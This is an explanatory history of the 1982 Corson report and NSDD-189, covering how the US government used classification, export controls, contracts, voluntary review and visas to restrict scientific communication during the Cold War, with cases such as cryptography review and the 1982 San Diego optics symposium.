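# The 1982 Corson report and NSDD-189, the US policy of leaving fundamental research unrestricted

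## How the US government can restrict scientific information

The Corson report and NSDD-189 established the US policy of leaving most scientific research open. The Corson report is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), by a 19-member panel led by the physicist Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel examined whether the Soviet Union was getting militarily useful technology through open science, and advised the government to leave most university research free of controls. President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on September 21, 1985. It made classification, the formal designation of information as secret, the normal means of restricting federally funded fundamental research. Fundamental research is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share,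 unlike proprietary research and industrial development.

The Corson report lists five ways the government can restrict scientific information: classification, export controls, conditions in research contracts, voluntary agreements with researchers, and limits on foreign visitors. The older controls were developed for hardware and obvious secrets such as blueprints and weapons manuals. The National Academies panel attributed much of the controversy of the early 1980s to officials trying to apply these controls to scientific communication as well.

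### Classification

Presidents set the rules for classification by executive order. Under Reagan's 1982 order, about 7,000 officials worldwide could decide that information needed protection and mark it confidential, secret or top secret. They could do this only if they expected its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security. The order exempted basic research not clearly related to national security. To see classified material, a person must be found trustworthy, usually through a security clearance, and have an official reason to see it. Classification is the strictest of the five instruments because it restricts access for Americans as well as foreigners.

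Classification has a large gap because the government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. Its employees, contractors, licensees and grantees must safeguard that information. A company developing a chip with its own money for commercial customers is ordinarily outside the classification system.

Two statutes go further. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapons and nuclear power from the moment it exists, without any official action. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the Commissioner of Patents keep a patent application secret and withhold the patent. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, an appendix to the Corson report by the panel's staff consultant Mitchel Wallerstein, reports 243 new secrecy orders for fiscal year 1979, about 40 of them on unclassified research and development.

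### Export controls

Export law applies to anyone who sends controlled goods, or technical information about them, to a foreigner, even if the information is unclassified and the sender has never received government money.

The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military applications. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study for Congress, reproduces a page of the department's control list that includes machines for grinding gas turbine blades. These blades are used in both power stations and warplanes. A manufacturer needed a license to ship the machines anywhere except Canada.

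The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover arms and related technical data. An engineer needs a license before mailing unpublished drawings of a tank's gun to a factory, even in an allied country such as West Germany. The ITAR's munitions list is shorter than the Commerce list but includes cryptography, the science of codes.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers now call a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Ohio who teaches a visiting Hungarian colleague a controlled process for finishing turbine blades may have exported that process. Under the 1982 Export Administration Regulations (EAR), this depended on whether she knew the data would leave the country. The definition of export in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) included disclosures to foreign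 nationals at plant visits, briefings and symposia.

Most academics rarely had to deal with this, because the EAR gave them a standing exemption called a "general license." It covered published material, talks at open conferences, university teaching, and scientific information not directly and significantly related to industrial processes. The teaching exemption did not cover contract research tied closely to industrial design or production. The ITAR offered scientists much less, because its only exemption of real use to them was for data already in print.

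In fiscal year 1981, the Commerce Department processed more than 71,000 license applications and the State Department processed 35,800, nearly all for goods rather than data. State Department officials guessed that five to ten of their applications came from universities. The National Academies panel did not know whether that number would rise if more professors knew about the rules.

The Constitution limits how far these restrictions can go. A licensing requirement restricts speech before it happens, which American courts accept far less readily than punishment afterward. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld the ITAR, but only by confining them to data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the munitions list. In *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the Justice Department's Office of Legal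 Counsel restated its view that the government may require a license from a firm that helps a foreign enterprise develop sensitive technology. The office thought that, short of a grave and immediate threat, a university lecturer could not be required to get a license merely because a foreign listener might take unclassified information home.

### Contracts, voluntary review and visas

The government can also use contracts to restrict publication of research it funds. These restrictions can take any form both sides agree to, but they bind only those who accept the money. In January 1982, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, proposed using contracts this way. The department and the university would decide when they signed the contract whether a project was sensitive. If it was, researchers would submit their papers for government review before publication,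 and the department would have 30 to 60 days to object. After an objection, the author would have to change the paper or seek a license.

Such a contract restriction would have gone beyond export law as officials then applied it, since it covered publication of unclassified work inside the United States. The constitutional objection was also weaker, because the university would have agreed to the restriction in advance. A university could decline the contract, but this was harder because the federal government was a major source of research money.

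Voluntary agreements have no legal force. Under the one used in cryptography in 1982, researchers sent papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking service, when they submitted them to a journal. If the agency saw a problem, it tried to negotiate changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could go to a committee with two members appointed by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. About 50 papers had been through this process by the time the panel wrote, and the agency had settled its few concerns amicably. That is a short record, and the agency had no way under the arrangement to review papers that authors chose not to send.

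Visa controls restrict information only indirectly, by limiting foreign scientists' access to the country. A scientist who is refused a visa can still read the journals. Consular officers can refuse a visa if they have reason to believe that the applicant would endanger American security. The applicant has the burden of proof, and courts seldom intervene. For exchange visitors from Communist countries, the State Department takes advice from an intelligence body called the Committee on Exchanges, and it can restrict what a visitor does after arrival. The National Academies panel found that officials rarely used visas to keep technology from leaving the country. They had too many applications and too little information about the applicants, and nobody had settled whether technology transfer was a proper ground for refusal.

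### Why the matter became urgent around 1980

Most of these instruments were decades old by 1980. Export controls dated from 1940 and the ITAR from 1954. The amount of contact with the Soviet Union and the kind of technology involved had changed since then.

The contact was deliberate policy. The American and Soviet academies of science had exchanged visitors since 1959, but contact grew much more during détente, the relaxation of Cold War tension in the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1974 the two governments signed eleven agreements on science and technology. Trade mattered more to the policy than science did. According to Wallerstein, the Nixon administration and its two successors hoped that access to American goods would give the Soviet Union a reason to respect the status quo abroad. The Soviets most wanted high technology, and much of the new trade was in dual-use products such as computers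 and machines for grinding ball bearings.

American trade with the Communist world, including China, was small, totaling $6.3 billion in 1978 according to the Office of Technology Assessment. But the agreements also led American companies into technical cooperation deals with the Soviet Union. Some of these deals called for exchanging technology without any product, and the Commerce Department often learned the details only when a company applied for an export license. In 1974 a House subcommittee looked into charges that secrets were leaking this way, but outside experts and officials from the Defense, State and Commerce departments discounted them.

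Such confidence was harder to maintain after the Kama River affair. Kama was a Soviet truck factory, the largest in the world, with American equipment that included an IBM computer. The Nixon and Ford administrations had licensed the sales. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), an update of the earlier study, reports began to arrive in the late 1970s that the Soviet military was using the trucks and that Kama engines were going into military vehicles. The Secretary of Commerce held that no one had violated a license, because the licenses did not specify what the plant's output could be used for.

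Dual-use technology also made information harder to control inside the United States. Companies were funding research in microelectronics, robotics and cryptography for purely civilian purposes, so the government no longer had a monopoly on new knowledge in those fields, and neither classification nor contract terms could restrict much of it. In microelectronics, physicists were doing fundamental work alongside engineers developing production "recipes." The National Academies panel listed the perception of these developments among the causes of official alarm, along with the perception that the American military lead was shrinking.

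The Pentagon's answer to the problem had come from a task force of company and government members led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments. In February 1976 the task force published its report for the Defense Science Board, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, generally known as the Bucy report. It had studied the airframe, jet engine, instrument and solid-state electronics industries, and it concluded that the government was guarding finished products when it should have been guarding know-how, the practical skill in making something work. People learn know-how by taking part and seldom write it down, and it could not be recalled once released. Selling a finished product usually gave away little of it, because taking the product apart rarely revealed how to make it.

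The Defense Science Board task force ranked 17 channels for transferring technology to another country by how well they conveyed know-how. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licenses with extensive teaching and by joint ventures. Commercial literature and trade exhibits came last. Because channels conveyed more know-how when the donor was more active, the task force wanted tight control of the active channels and much lighter treatment of ordinary product sales. It also wanted officials to refuse sales that would give the receiving country a revolutionary jump in technology. They could approve sales that provided only the next increment, since the country would soon get there anyway.

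The task force itself called the ranking arbitrary. It recorded the judgment of people who knew their industries well, and the four groups agreed closely, but nobody had measured anything. The groups considered only the channels that industrial firms encountered and did not study the US-Soviet commissions set up under the détente agreements. The Bucy report therefore offers almost no evidence on whether universities were leaking technology.

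In the task force's ranking, a journal article looks much like the passive channels at the bottom, while a foreign researcher who spends a year in an American laboratory looks more like the active ones near the top. The task force also called for better control of the training of Communist countries' citizens at advanced American institutes.

The Defense Department adopted the Bucy approach as policy in 1977. Two years later, in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which would then become part of the Commerce Department's control list. The list was to emphasize, in wording taken almost directly from the task force, design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment for making and testing products, and goods that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how. Congress meant the list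 to make controls narrower as well as more precise, and the Act as a whole leaned toward encouraging exports.

The list turned out to be broad. The National Academies panel counted about 700 pages and the Office of Technology Assessment counted 800. It included many technologies with mainly civilian uses. Much of it was classified, so exporters could not look up what it covered. By 1983 the Commerce Department was using only a small part of it in its own reviews. The direction of policy mattered more to scientists than any particular entry, because a system built to stop the export of know-how has to cover data and conversations as well as goods.

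Three months after the Act became law, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter cut grain sales and in early January 1980 suspended all outstanding licenses for controlled exports to the Soviet Union. More than 1,000 licenses came back to the Commerce Department. Over 500 of them had already expired or been used, and after review the department reinstated 281 and revoked 120. The United States also stopped asking its allies for exceptions to their joint embargo list, and persuaded them to stop requesting exceptions too. In the 18 months to September 1981, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government denied every application to sell high technology to the Soviet Union.

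Scientific relations also cooled, partly because Moscow sent the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. According to Wallerstein, in early 1980 the federal government began trying harder to keep unclassified research from foreigners, starting that February with a conference on bubble memory, a form of computer storage.

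## Restricted meetings, visitors and papers, 1977 to 1985

The bubble memory conference of February 1980 was the first open scientific meeting that the Commerce Department disrupted under its export rules. Cryptographers had run into the arms-export rules more than two years earlier. They eventually reached a settlement with the NSA, and by 1982 a senior intelligence official was urging other scientists to accept a similar one.

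### Cryptography and voluntary review

In the 1970s businesses began keeping valuable records on computers, and university researchers began publishing new ways to encrypt them. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, scheduled a symposium that included several papers on these methods. Before the symposium, an IEEE member named Joseph Meyer wrote to the society's headquarters to warn that the speakers and the IEEE itself might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the statute behind the ITAR. Cryptography was on the munitions list, so a talk to an audience that included foreigners could count as an unlicensed arms export.

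Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), another appendix to the Corson report. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from the universities. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

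In the next two cases the government acted officially, under the Invention Secrecy Act. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the principles of the device to anyone except federal agents, under penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order covering a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order that October.

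In *Cryptography* (1982), a public television discussion on The MacNeil-Lehrer Report, Davida explained why he had fought the order. His work rested on fairly simple mathematics, which he thought nobody could keep secret. Anyone with the right program could turn an ordinary computer into an encryption machine, and Japanese, German and British companies also made encryption chips. He also saw encryption as the only effective protection for computerized medical and credit records. Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel until October 1981, replied that the government expected only an incremental advantage over its adversaries, not a perfect barrier.

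Davida and Schwartz drew opposite conclusions from the NSA's secrecy. Davida argued that academics were unlikely to stumble on the agency's codes because they did not know what those codes were. Schwartz thought that, for the same reason, they could not tell when a paper was dangerous. Outsiders had no way to check his concern. According to Wallerstein, the agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn something that exposed American ones. Some American coding equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after World War II, so a new discovery could shorten the useful life of many old machines.

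By 1980 the dispute had spread to research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds basic research, had agreed in 1977 to show its cryptography proposals to the NSA, but would not accept a recommendation against funding without reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, and suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding instead. The NSF gave Adleman his grant that December, on the new condition that he report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials decided.

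Rivest's university, MIT, found that this condition conflicted with its policy. It also thought the condition unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment. The NSF and MIT negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which produced a broader settlement. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but proposed a voluntary system instead, partly because they felt unable to judge the need for secrecy without security clearances, which they had neither sought nor obtained. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily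 if review was voluntary.

Under the plan, the NSA would return manuscripts promptly and explain its requests as far as it could. The science adviser would appoint three of the appeal committee's five members and the NSA the other two, so an author could appeal outside the agency but not outside the government.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in actual coding systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would be a step toward a compulsory one. He did not object to sending the NSA his own papers, and on television he suggested that the agency simply get on researchers' mailing lists.

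Counts of the papers differ because they come from different dates. In April 1982, about six months after the system formally began, Schwartz put the number at 35. The NSA had blocked none of them, though a few authors had agreed to minor changes. Wallerstein later counted about 46, of which the NSA thought two had implications for national security. In February 1983 Corson, the panel's chairman, reported about 50 in *What price security?*, with changes proposed to "a couple." So the agency questioned roughly one paper in 25 and stopped none.

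Corson believed that some cryptographers had declined to take part. The NSA was not entirely satisfied because it received papers at the same time as the journals, and it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might get out before it could react.

### The bubble memory and fusion meetings

The American Vacuum Society, which sponsored the bubble memory conference, had invited scientists from Hungary, Poland, China and the Soviet Union. Five days before the opening, the Commerce Department told the organizers that technical talks to foreign nationals counted as exports, so they would need a license to admit scientists from Communist countries. Organizers and participants who did not comply could face heavy fines and up to ten years in prison, according to Physics Today's *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting* (1984). The society withdrew the invitations.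 Other foreign participants had to sign agreements not to "re-export" what they learned.

The EAR did not require a license for talks at open meetings, but the department defined "open" narrowly. Anyone had to be able to attend, and the material had to be published, or due to be published, in the open literature. The Vacuum Society published proceedings for only a few of its meetings, so an ordinary conference could easily fail the second test. That fall, Physics Today reported, FBI agents questioned two organizers of the society's national symposium to find out whether it would meet the department's definition. Its proceedings were due for publication, so it went ahead as planned.

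The February 1980 meeting on inertial-confinement fusion, in which lasers or particle beams compress fuel until its atoms fuse, was much larger. The Optical Society of America and the IEEE sponsored it. The government restricted this meeting through visas instead of export licenses. The State Department told the organizers it would refuse visas to eight Soviet scientists, which kept them out without making the organizers responsible for what anyone said.

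The Vacuum Society responded by campaigning for an exemption from the export rules for talks at any meeting open to the public, with or without published proceedings. It argued that companies rarely reveal detailed manufacturing methods at conferences, because competitors are listening, and that other useful technical information is soon published anyway. The first point fits the Bucy report's finding that know-how seldom travels through passive channels. John Vossen, a past president of the society, warned that meetings would "just dry up" if scientific societies had to act as "cops and censors."

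In April 1981 Norman Ramsey, chairman of the American Institute of Physics' governing board, asked President Reagan to define an open meeting more specifically. He also wanted individual speakers, rather than the organizers, to be responsible for complying. That October Gerjuoy (1981), writing for the American Physical Society's public affairs panel, asked the agencies to draft any new rules with working scientists and university administrators.

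### Foreign visitors and the university presidents' letter

The export rules also began to affect campuses in 1980. That fall Cornell was expecting an Eastern European visitor in its electrical engineering department. The Commerce Department told the university to guarantee that the visitor would receive only information that was already public. Discussing any research sponsored by government or industry would require a license. Cornell decided that the restriction would be hard to enforce and unfair to the visitor, and withdrew the invitation.

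A larger dispute began over the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program (VHSIC), a $225 million Pentagon effort to develop advanced electronics for weapons. On December 12, 1980, its director, Larry Sumney, sent contractors a memorandum, most of which dealt with reviewing papers on how to make or use the circuits. At the end, Sumney wrote that basic research was not generally controlled, but that his office preferred that only US citizens work on it. That year, a third of first-year graduate students in physics were not US citizens. According to Physics Today, Sumney sent the memorandum because Congress had directed that the program come under the ITAR.

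In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested to the secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense. The National Academies panel later reprinted their protest as *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1981). They objected in general to extending export restrictions to universities, and used the VHSIC program as an example. They argued that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify the whole program, which they called self-defeating because "the science underlying high technologies cannot be put back into the bottle." Most universities considered classified research incompatible with their purposes, and most of the scientists would rather change fields than accept such limits on their research and teaching.

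Sumney replied that the publication rules did not threaten universities, because all their VHSIC work counted as basic research. But he thought professors might someday have to accept some limits, since they already kept companies' secrets when they worked as consultants. The comparison leaves out graduate students, who do much of the work in a university laboratory but need not be involved in a professor's consulting.

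In response to the protest, the Defense Science Board set up a task force under William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. It recommended leaving basic research free of controls, as the presidents wanted. Work with commercial value would come under the EAR, and dual-use work of distinct military sensitivity under the ITAR. The government would classify technology with only military uses. Ackland and Atlas (1982) reported in the *Chicago Tribune*, in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, that major universities still declined to join the program because of its restrictions on foreigners and publication.

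Meanwhile, the State Department was asking professors to limit what individual visitors could see. In September 1981 Keith Powell, an official there, wrote to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota about Qi Yulu, a Chinese scholar in the scientist's department. Powell suggested keeping Qi away from unpublished government-funded work, source code and hardware designs. He also wanted to know in advance about any visits Qi made to industrial or research facilities.

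The university's president, C. Peter Magrath, answered that Minnesota did no classified research but had unpublished government-funded research across campus. He wrote that the university could follow the travel request only by confining Qi to the student union or calling the State Department several times a day. Powell replied that he had meant only to start a conversation and find out whether export law applied. He acknowledged that reporting travel was the visitor's responsibility. Magrath still refused to put the professor in direct contact with Powell, and asked for any further requests in writing so that the university's lawyers could review them. The National Academies printed the whole exchange, which shows that Powell made concessions after the university asked about his authority.

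Soviet visitors were in a weaker position because most came on official exchanges and the State Department could attach conditions to their visits. In 1982 it cleared the chemist Mikhail Gololobov to visit MIT on condition that his hosts keep him away from genetic engineering, research on nutrition and food supplements, and anything the Pentagon funded. MIT's provost, Francis Low, told the National Academy of Sciences that the university could neither accept nor enforce these conditions.

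The best-known case involved N. V. Umnov, a Soviet expert on robotics. In December 1981 the National Academy of Sciences, which ran the exchange, passed on the State Department's conditions for his visit to Stanford, Wisconsin, Ohio State and Auburn. Umnov could see work in robotics only at the theoretical level. He could not visit industrial facilities or have access to any research funded by the Defense Department, even if it was unclassified. Stanford replied that it could not receive him on these terms, and researchers at all four universities said that the terms conflicted with the spirit of open scientific communication. The two sides found no compromise. According to Ackland and Atlas, the department then seemed to relent but refused Umnov a visa.

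By June 1982, Physics Today reported, officials had used export rules to restrict foreign students and scholars at Stanford, MIT, Wisconsin, Minnesota and Iowa.

### Inman's warning and the scientists' replies

By then the argument had moved from letters between officials and universities into the press. In 1981 the Defense Department published *Soviet Military Power*, which criticized the loss of technology through exchanges, conferences, unclassified reports and scientific journals. William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), answered in the journal *Science* that this same openness had made American technology superior and so contributed to American military strength. In the same issue, Deputy Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci replied that the scientists the Soviet Union sent were often directly involved in military research.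 He also considered most of the exchanges one-sided.

On January 7, 1982, Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, spoke at the AAAS annual meeting. *Aviation Week* published a version of his argument as *Classifying Science* (Inman 1982). He described a tension between scientists' desire to publish freely and the government's need to keep some information from adversaries. To balance the two, he proposed that scientists voluntarily submit their work to intelligence agencies for review before publication.

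Newspapers focused on Inman's warning of what would happen if scientists refused. A *Washington Post* report, reposted in Gilmore's *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (1994), quotes him predicting a "tidal wave" of public outrage and laws restricting scientists. The Harvard Crimson's *Ex CIA Official Forsees New Government Science Links* (1982) lists the fields he named as computer hardware and software, lasers, crop projections and cryptology.

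Carey told The MacNeil-Lehrer Report in April that scientists had reacted with "consternation and disbelief." He praised Inman as a public servant and accepted that voluntary censorship differed from compulsory. He objected mainly to the breadth of the proposal, because Inman had listed whole fields without separating science from applied technology. Carey compared research to billiards, with one scientist's idea bouncing off the thinking of others, and thought prior review would interfere with this.

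Carey guessed that science accounted for one or two percent of the leakage. On the same program, the host put a similar figure to Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense. Bryen answered that the Pentagon had tried to work out how much the Soviet Union got through each channel and did not know. The government was therefore asking scientists to accept restrictions without knowing how much of the leakage came from them. The Pentagon did have many examples of sensitive technology ending up in Soviet military hardware.

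It was also unclear whether the cryptographers' system would work elsewhere. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA was expert in it because it used cryptography every day. No agency was in that position for computer software or lasers. Bryen said that if voluntary restraint failed, the Pentagon could also bring more of its contract research in-house, but he thought this unlikely.

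In February 1982 the dispute led to the creation of the Corson panel, under the National Academy of Sciences. Inman left the government later that year. By October he was more optimistic about relations between scientists and the government, partly because of the panel's report.

### The San Diego papers

The largest intervention of the period came as the panel was finishing its work. The Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) held its annual technical symposium in San Diego from August 23 to 27, 1982, with scientists from 30 countries. The Defense Department told some authors less than ten days beforehand that they could not present their papers. Many others found out only when they arrived.

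The night before the meeting, the Commerce Department sent the organizers a telegram warning that some talks might violate its export regulations. According to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (1983), Defense Department officials then called speakers one by one to a hotel room. They asked whether a defense agency had sponsored the work and whether the speaker had clearance for the paper. One engineer said nobody had asked him to withdraw, but he pulled his presentations because he was afraid of the penalties for breaking export law.

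Accounts differ on how many papers the authors withdrew. Science News reported about 100 in early September, and Ackland and Atlas reported more than 90 of some 500 later that month. Wallerstein gives over 150 of 626, and Physics Today gave the same figures the following June. Corson wrote of nearly 150. The higher figure is probably right, since it comes with an exact total, though the later accounts may have taken it from the panel. By that count, the symposium lost about a quarter of its papers.

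The Defense Department gave two reasons. Its spokesman, James Freeman, told Science News that most of the papers fell under the ITAR, so the authors needed a license to present them to an audience that included Soviet and Eastern European participants. All of the papers also came from Defense Department contracts, and the authors had not completed the clearance procedures. Freeman said the department acted late because many papers had reached it only two or three weeks before the meeting. Another official, who asked Science News not to name him, attributed the action to a "step-up" in enforcement that came from growing concern at the CIA and elsewhere, and from the Reagan administration's attitude to releasing scientific information.

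Four Soviet scientists attended. Bryen told the *Tribune* that the department had averted "a significant security disaster." At least one paper, on small deformable mirrors, had a plausible military use. Such mirrors were a step toward large ones that could send a laser beam via satellite to submerged submarines. But the department also stopped two papers by Hajime Sakai, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Massachusetts, which did not allow secret research. Sakai said that everything in the papers was either in the open literature or from his group's own experiment.

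By February 1983 Corson expected many of the papers to be cleared after all and published in the proceedings. The department may have obtained changes first, but if officials could clear that many within months, the original decisions had covered far more than the dangerous papers. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the incident "unfortunate and ill-timed" but accepted that concern about technology transfer was legitimate.

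The withdrawals continued after San Diego. In November 1982 the Pentagon had several invited papers on blue-green lasers withdrawn from an Optical Society meeting in Tucson. About a month after San Diego, the society and the IEEE had lined up three speakers on military uses of optical fibers for a February 1983 meeting in New Orleans, although the society's executive director, Jarus Quinn, thought approval very unlikely. The Army labeled one of the papers "sensitive," and its author, a civilian Army scientist, withdrew it. The other two speakers withdrew theirs too, so the organizers canceled the session. Physics Today reported that Hughes Aircraft displayed a fiber system with possible uses in an antitank missile in a nearby exhibit hall throughout the meeting, and that the Army did not object.

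In September 1982 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, directed that new and renewed contracts for basic research require scientists to send in their papers before publication. He stressed that this review was "for comment and not for approval." The Pentagon had also begun stamping some papers with a notice that releasing them to foreigners without a license was a crime. It adopted the notices after lawyers asked whether direct restrictions on scientific communication violated the First Amendment. Authors of stamped papers had to decide for themselves whether to release them, and a wrong decision could bring two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

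### Restricted sessions

In November 1983 the FBI arrested an East German physicist, Alfred Zehe, at the Vacuum Society's annual symposium in Boston and charged him with espionage. The charges concerned classified Navy documents, which an informant had passed to East German officials and to Zehe with the FBI's knowledge. According to the FBI's affidavit, Zehe spent only brief periods at the meeting. The arrest nevertheless seemed to confirm that spies were using scientific conferences, and reporters asked the society's president, John Arthur, whether the society had been lax in screening participants. Arthur noted that none of the technical sessions dealt with classified information and that the exhibits consisted of commercial equipment.

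By 1985 the Pentagon had another way to deal with sensitive papers: it let scientists present them without foreigners in the room. That April, just before SPIE's annual meeting in Washington, it placed limits on about 30 papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* (1985). Researchers could not present some of them at all, and could present the others only if foreign citizens stayed out. The legal basis was clearer than it had been in San Diego, because the researchers had agreed to government review before publication as a condition of their Defense Department grants. They also had reason to cooperate, since a refusal could hurt their chances of another grant.

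Other federal grants carried the same kind of condition. A Harvard report on government restrictions, whose introduction The Harvard Crimson printed in February 1985, found that several federal departments and agencies now required prepublication review. Some applied it to research with no connection to national security.

Scientific societies had more freedom to refuse than individual grant holders. In 1985 the presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, objecting that the Pentagon was in effect creating a new class of secrets by limiting who could hear unclassified work. They told him that their societies would not sponsor closed or restricted sessions (Raloff, 1986, *Controls on Sensitive Research*).

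Other societies were less firm. The *AAAS Survey* of 1986 asked societies about their policies on foreign attendance. Among AAAS affiliates with a policy, 12 prohibited sponsoring restricted or closed meetings, and six would sponsor them under some circumstances. Many had no policy. Eight unaffiliated societies also replied, too few to generalize from. Five of them reported trouble with the government over foreign attendance. For at least three, the trouble came from controls on a single field, composite materials, where the government was restricting nearly every paper from research it had funded.

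## How the Soviet Union acquired Western technology

Officials justified the restrictions on meetings, visitors and papers by pointing to Western technology in Soviet weapons. Hardly anyone doubted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of Western technology, but people disagreed about how much of it had come from open science. The Corson panel spent part of 1982 trying to find out.

### The Corson panel's inquiry

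Every member of the National Academies panel attended secret briefings by the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a new interagency committee on technology transfer. Six members with the highest security clearances also met intelligence officials in May and June to hear more sensitive material. They reported to the rest of the panel, and an unclassified version of their report appeared as Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*.

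The panel divided technology transfer into four steps. An adversary tries to obtain information, the information reaches the adversary's country, engineers there absorb it into their own technology, and this improves the country's military strength. For example, a Soviet official who mails home an American paper on radar has completed the first two steps. The paper does military harm only if a design bureau uses it to build a better radar.

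The panel had good evidence that the Soviet effort to collect Western technology was huge and well organized. The KGB had hundreds of "scientific officers" around the world, and Deutch and colleagues thought that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union worked on sorting and distributing unclassified foreign material. Some significant losses were also well documented, including many hundreds of pieces of equipment for making microchips. But the panel had only incomplete evidence of how well the Soviet military absorbed what it got, and only fragmentary evidence of what difference it made.

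None of the documented cases of significant loss involved open scientific communication. The panel asked representatives of all the US intelligence agencies, and they had no specific evidence that information from American academic sources had damaged national security. The panel concluded that science accounted for "a very small part" of the technology transfer up to that time. It accepted that open publication of basic research had added to scientific knowledge in the Soviet Union, as it had in other countries.

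The agencies had reports of Soviet and East European visitors abusing their status as guests. Some had studied subjects outside their agreed field or tried to get around limits on their travel. In one or two cases a visitor had clearly broken the law. The panel called these episodes disturbing but could not connect any of them to an improvement in a Soviet weapon. Some of the suspicious behavior was ordinary for a scientist, such as spending a lot of time in the library on unrelated subjects. Deutch and colleagues remarked that by this standard most American researchers would look suspect on their own campuses.

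The panel warned that its negative finding was open to different interpretations because the evidence was "incomplete and anecdotal." The interagency committee had received its assignment only in late 1981 and was still collecting incidents. To measure the loss through any one channel, analysts would have to trace information from an American source to a particular Soviet weapon in enough cases to generalize.

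Deutch and colleagues also cautioned that the intelligence agencies had concentrated on larger channels, such as espionage and illegal trade, and had not specifically studied open communication. This partly explains the absence of cases. Visitors from Communist countries were the exception, because the government's Committee on Exchanges had advised on their programs since the mid-1950s. The panel's finding is therefore better supported for these visitors than for journals and conferences.

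### The CIA's report and Inman's testimony

In April 1982 the CIA reported publicly that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained the "overwhelming majority" of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union acquired. The Library of Congress reprinted the report in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

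Most of its examples came from industry. William Bell, a radar engineer at a defense company, sold more than 20 classified reports to a Polish intelligence officer for $110,000. The Soviet Union legally bought American grinding machines that could produce the small precision bearings used in missile guidance. It also bought two huge floating drydocks for civilian use and gave them to its navy. The CIA estimated that the chip-making equipment the Soviets had acquired, if combined, could meet all their military needs for high-quality microelectronics.

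The CIA described one case from a scientific exchange in which a Soviet scientist managed to get assigned to work on fuel-air explosives, weapons that ignite a cloud of fuel. The CIA thought he had "almost certainly" gone home to work on related weapons. In the Corson panel's terms, this is evidence of an attempt and probably of a transfer, but the CIA was guessing about what he did afterward.

A secret version from February, the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), says that one East European intelligence service regularly invited American professors to teach at its country's universities so that it could choose some to recruit. A defector said the service seldom had to recruit American scientists, because they were so talkative. This claim is harder to check. Casual talk leaves few traces, so the panel might never have learned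 of losses of this kind. But the CIA gave no example of anything useful that a professor had let slip.

On May 11, 1982, Admiral Inman gave a Senate subcommittee the figures that both sides later used. He said Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70 percent of the acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organizations, such as the trade ministry. Only "a small percentage" came from direct technical exchanges involving scientists and students (Inman, 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*).

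Inman gave no method for these estimates, and Bryen had admitted a month earlier that the Pentagon had no such breakdown. The estimates are best read as the informed opinion of intelligence officials, which Deutch and colleagues came to share after their briefings.

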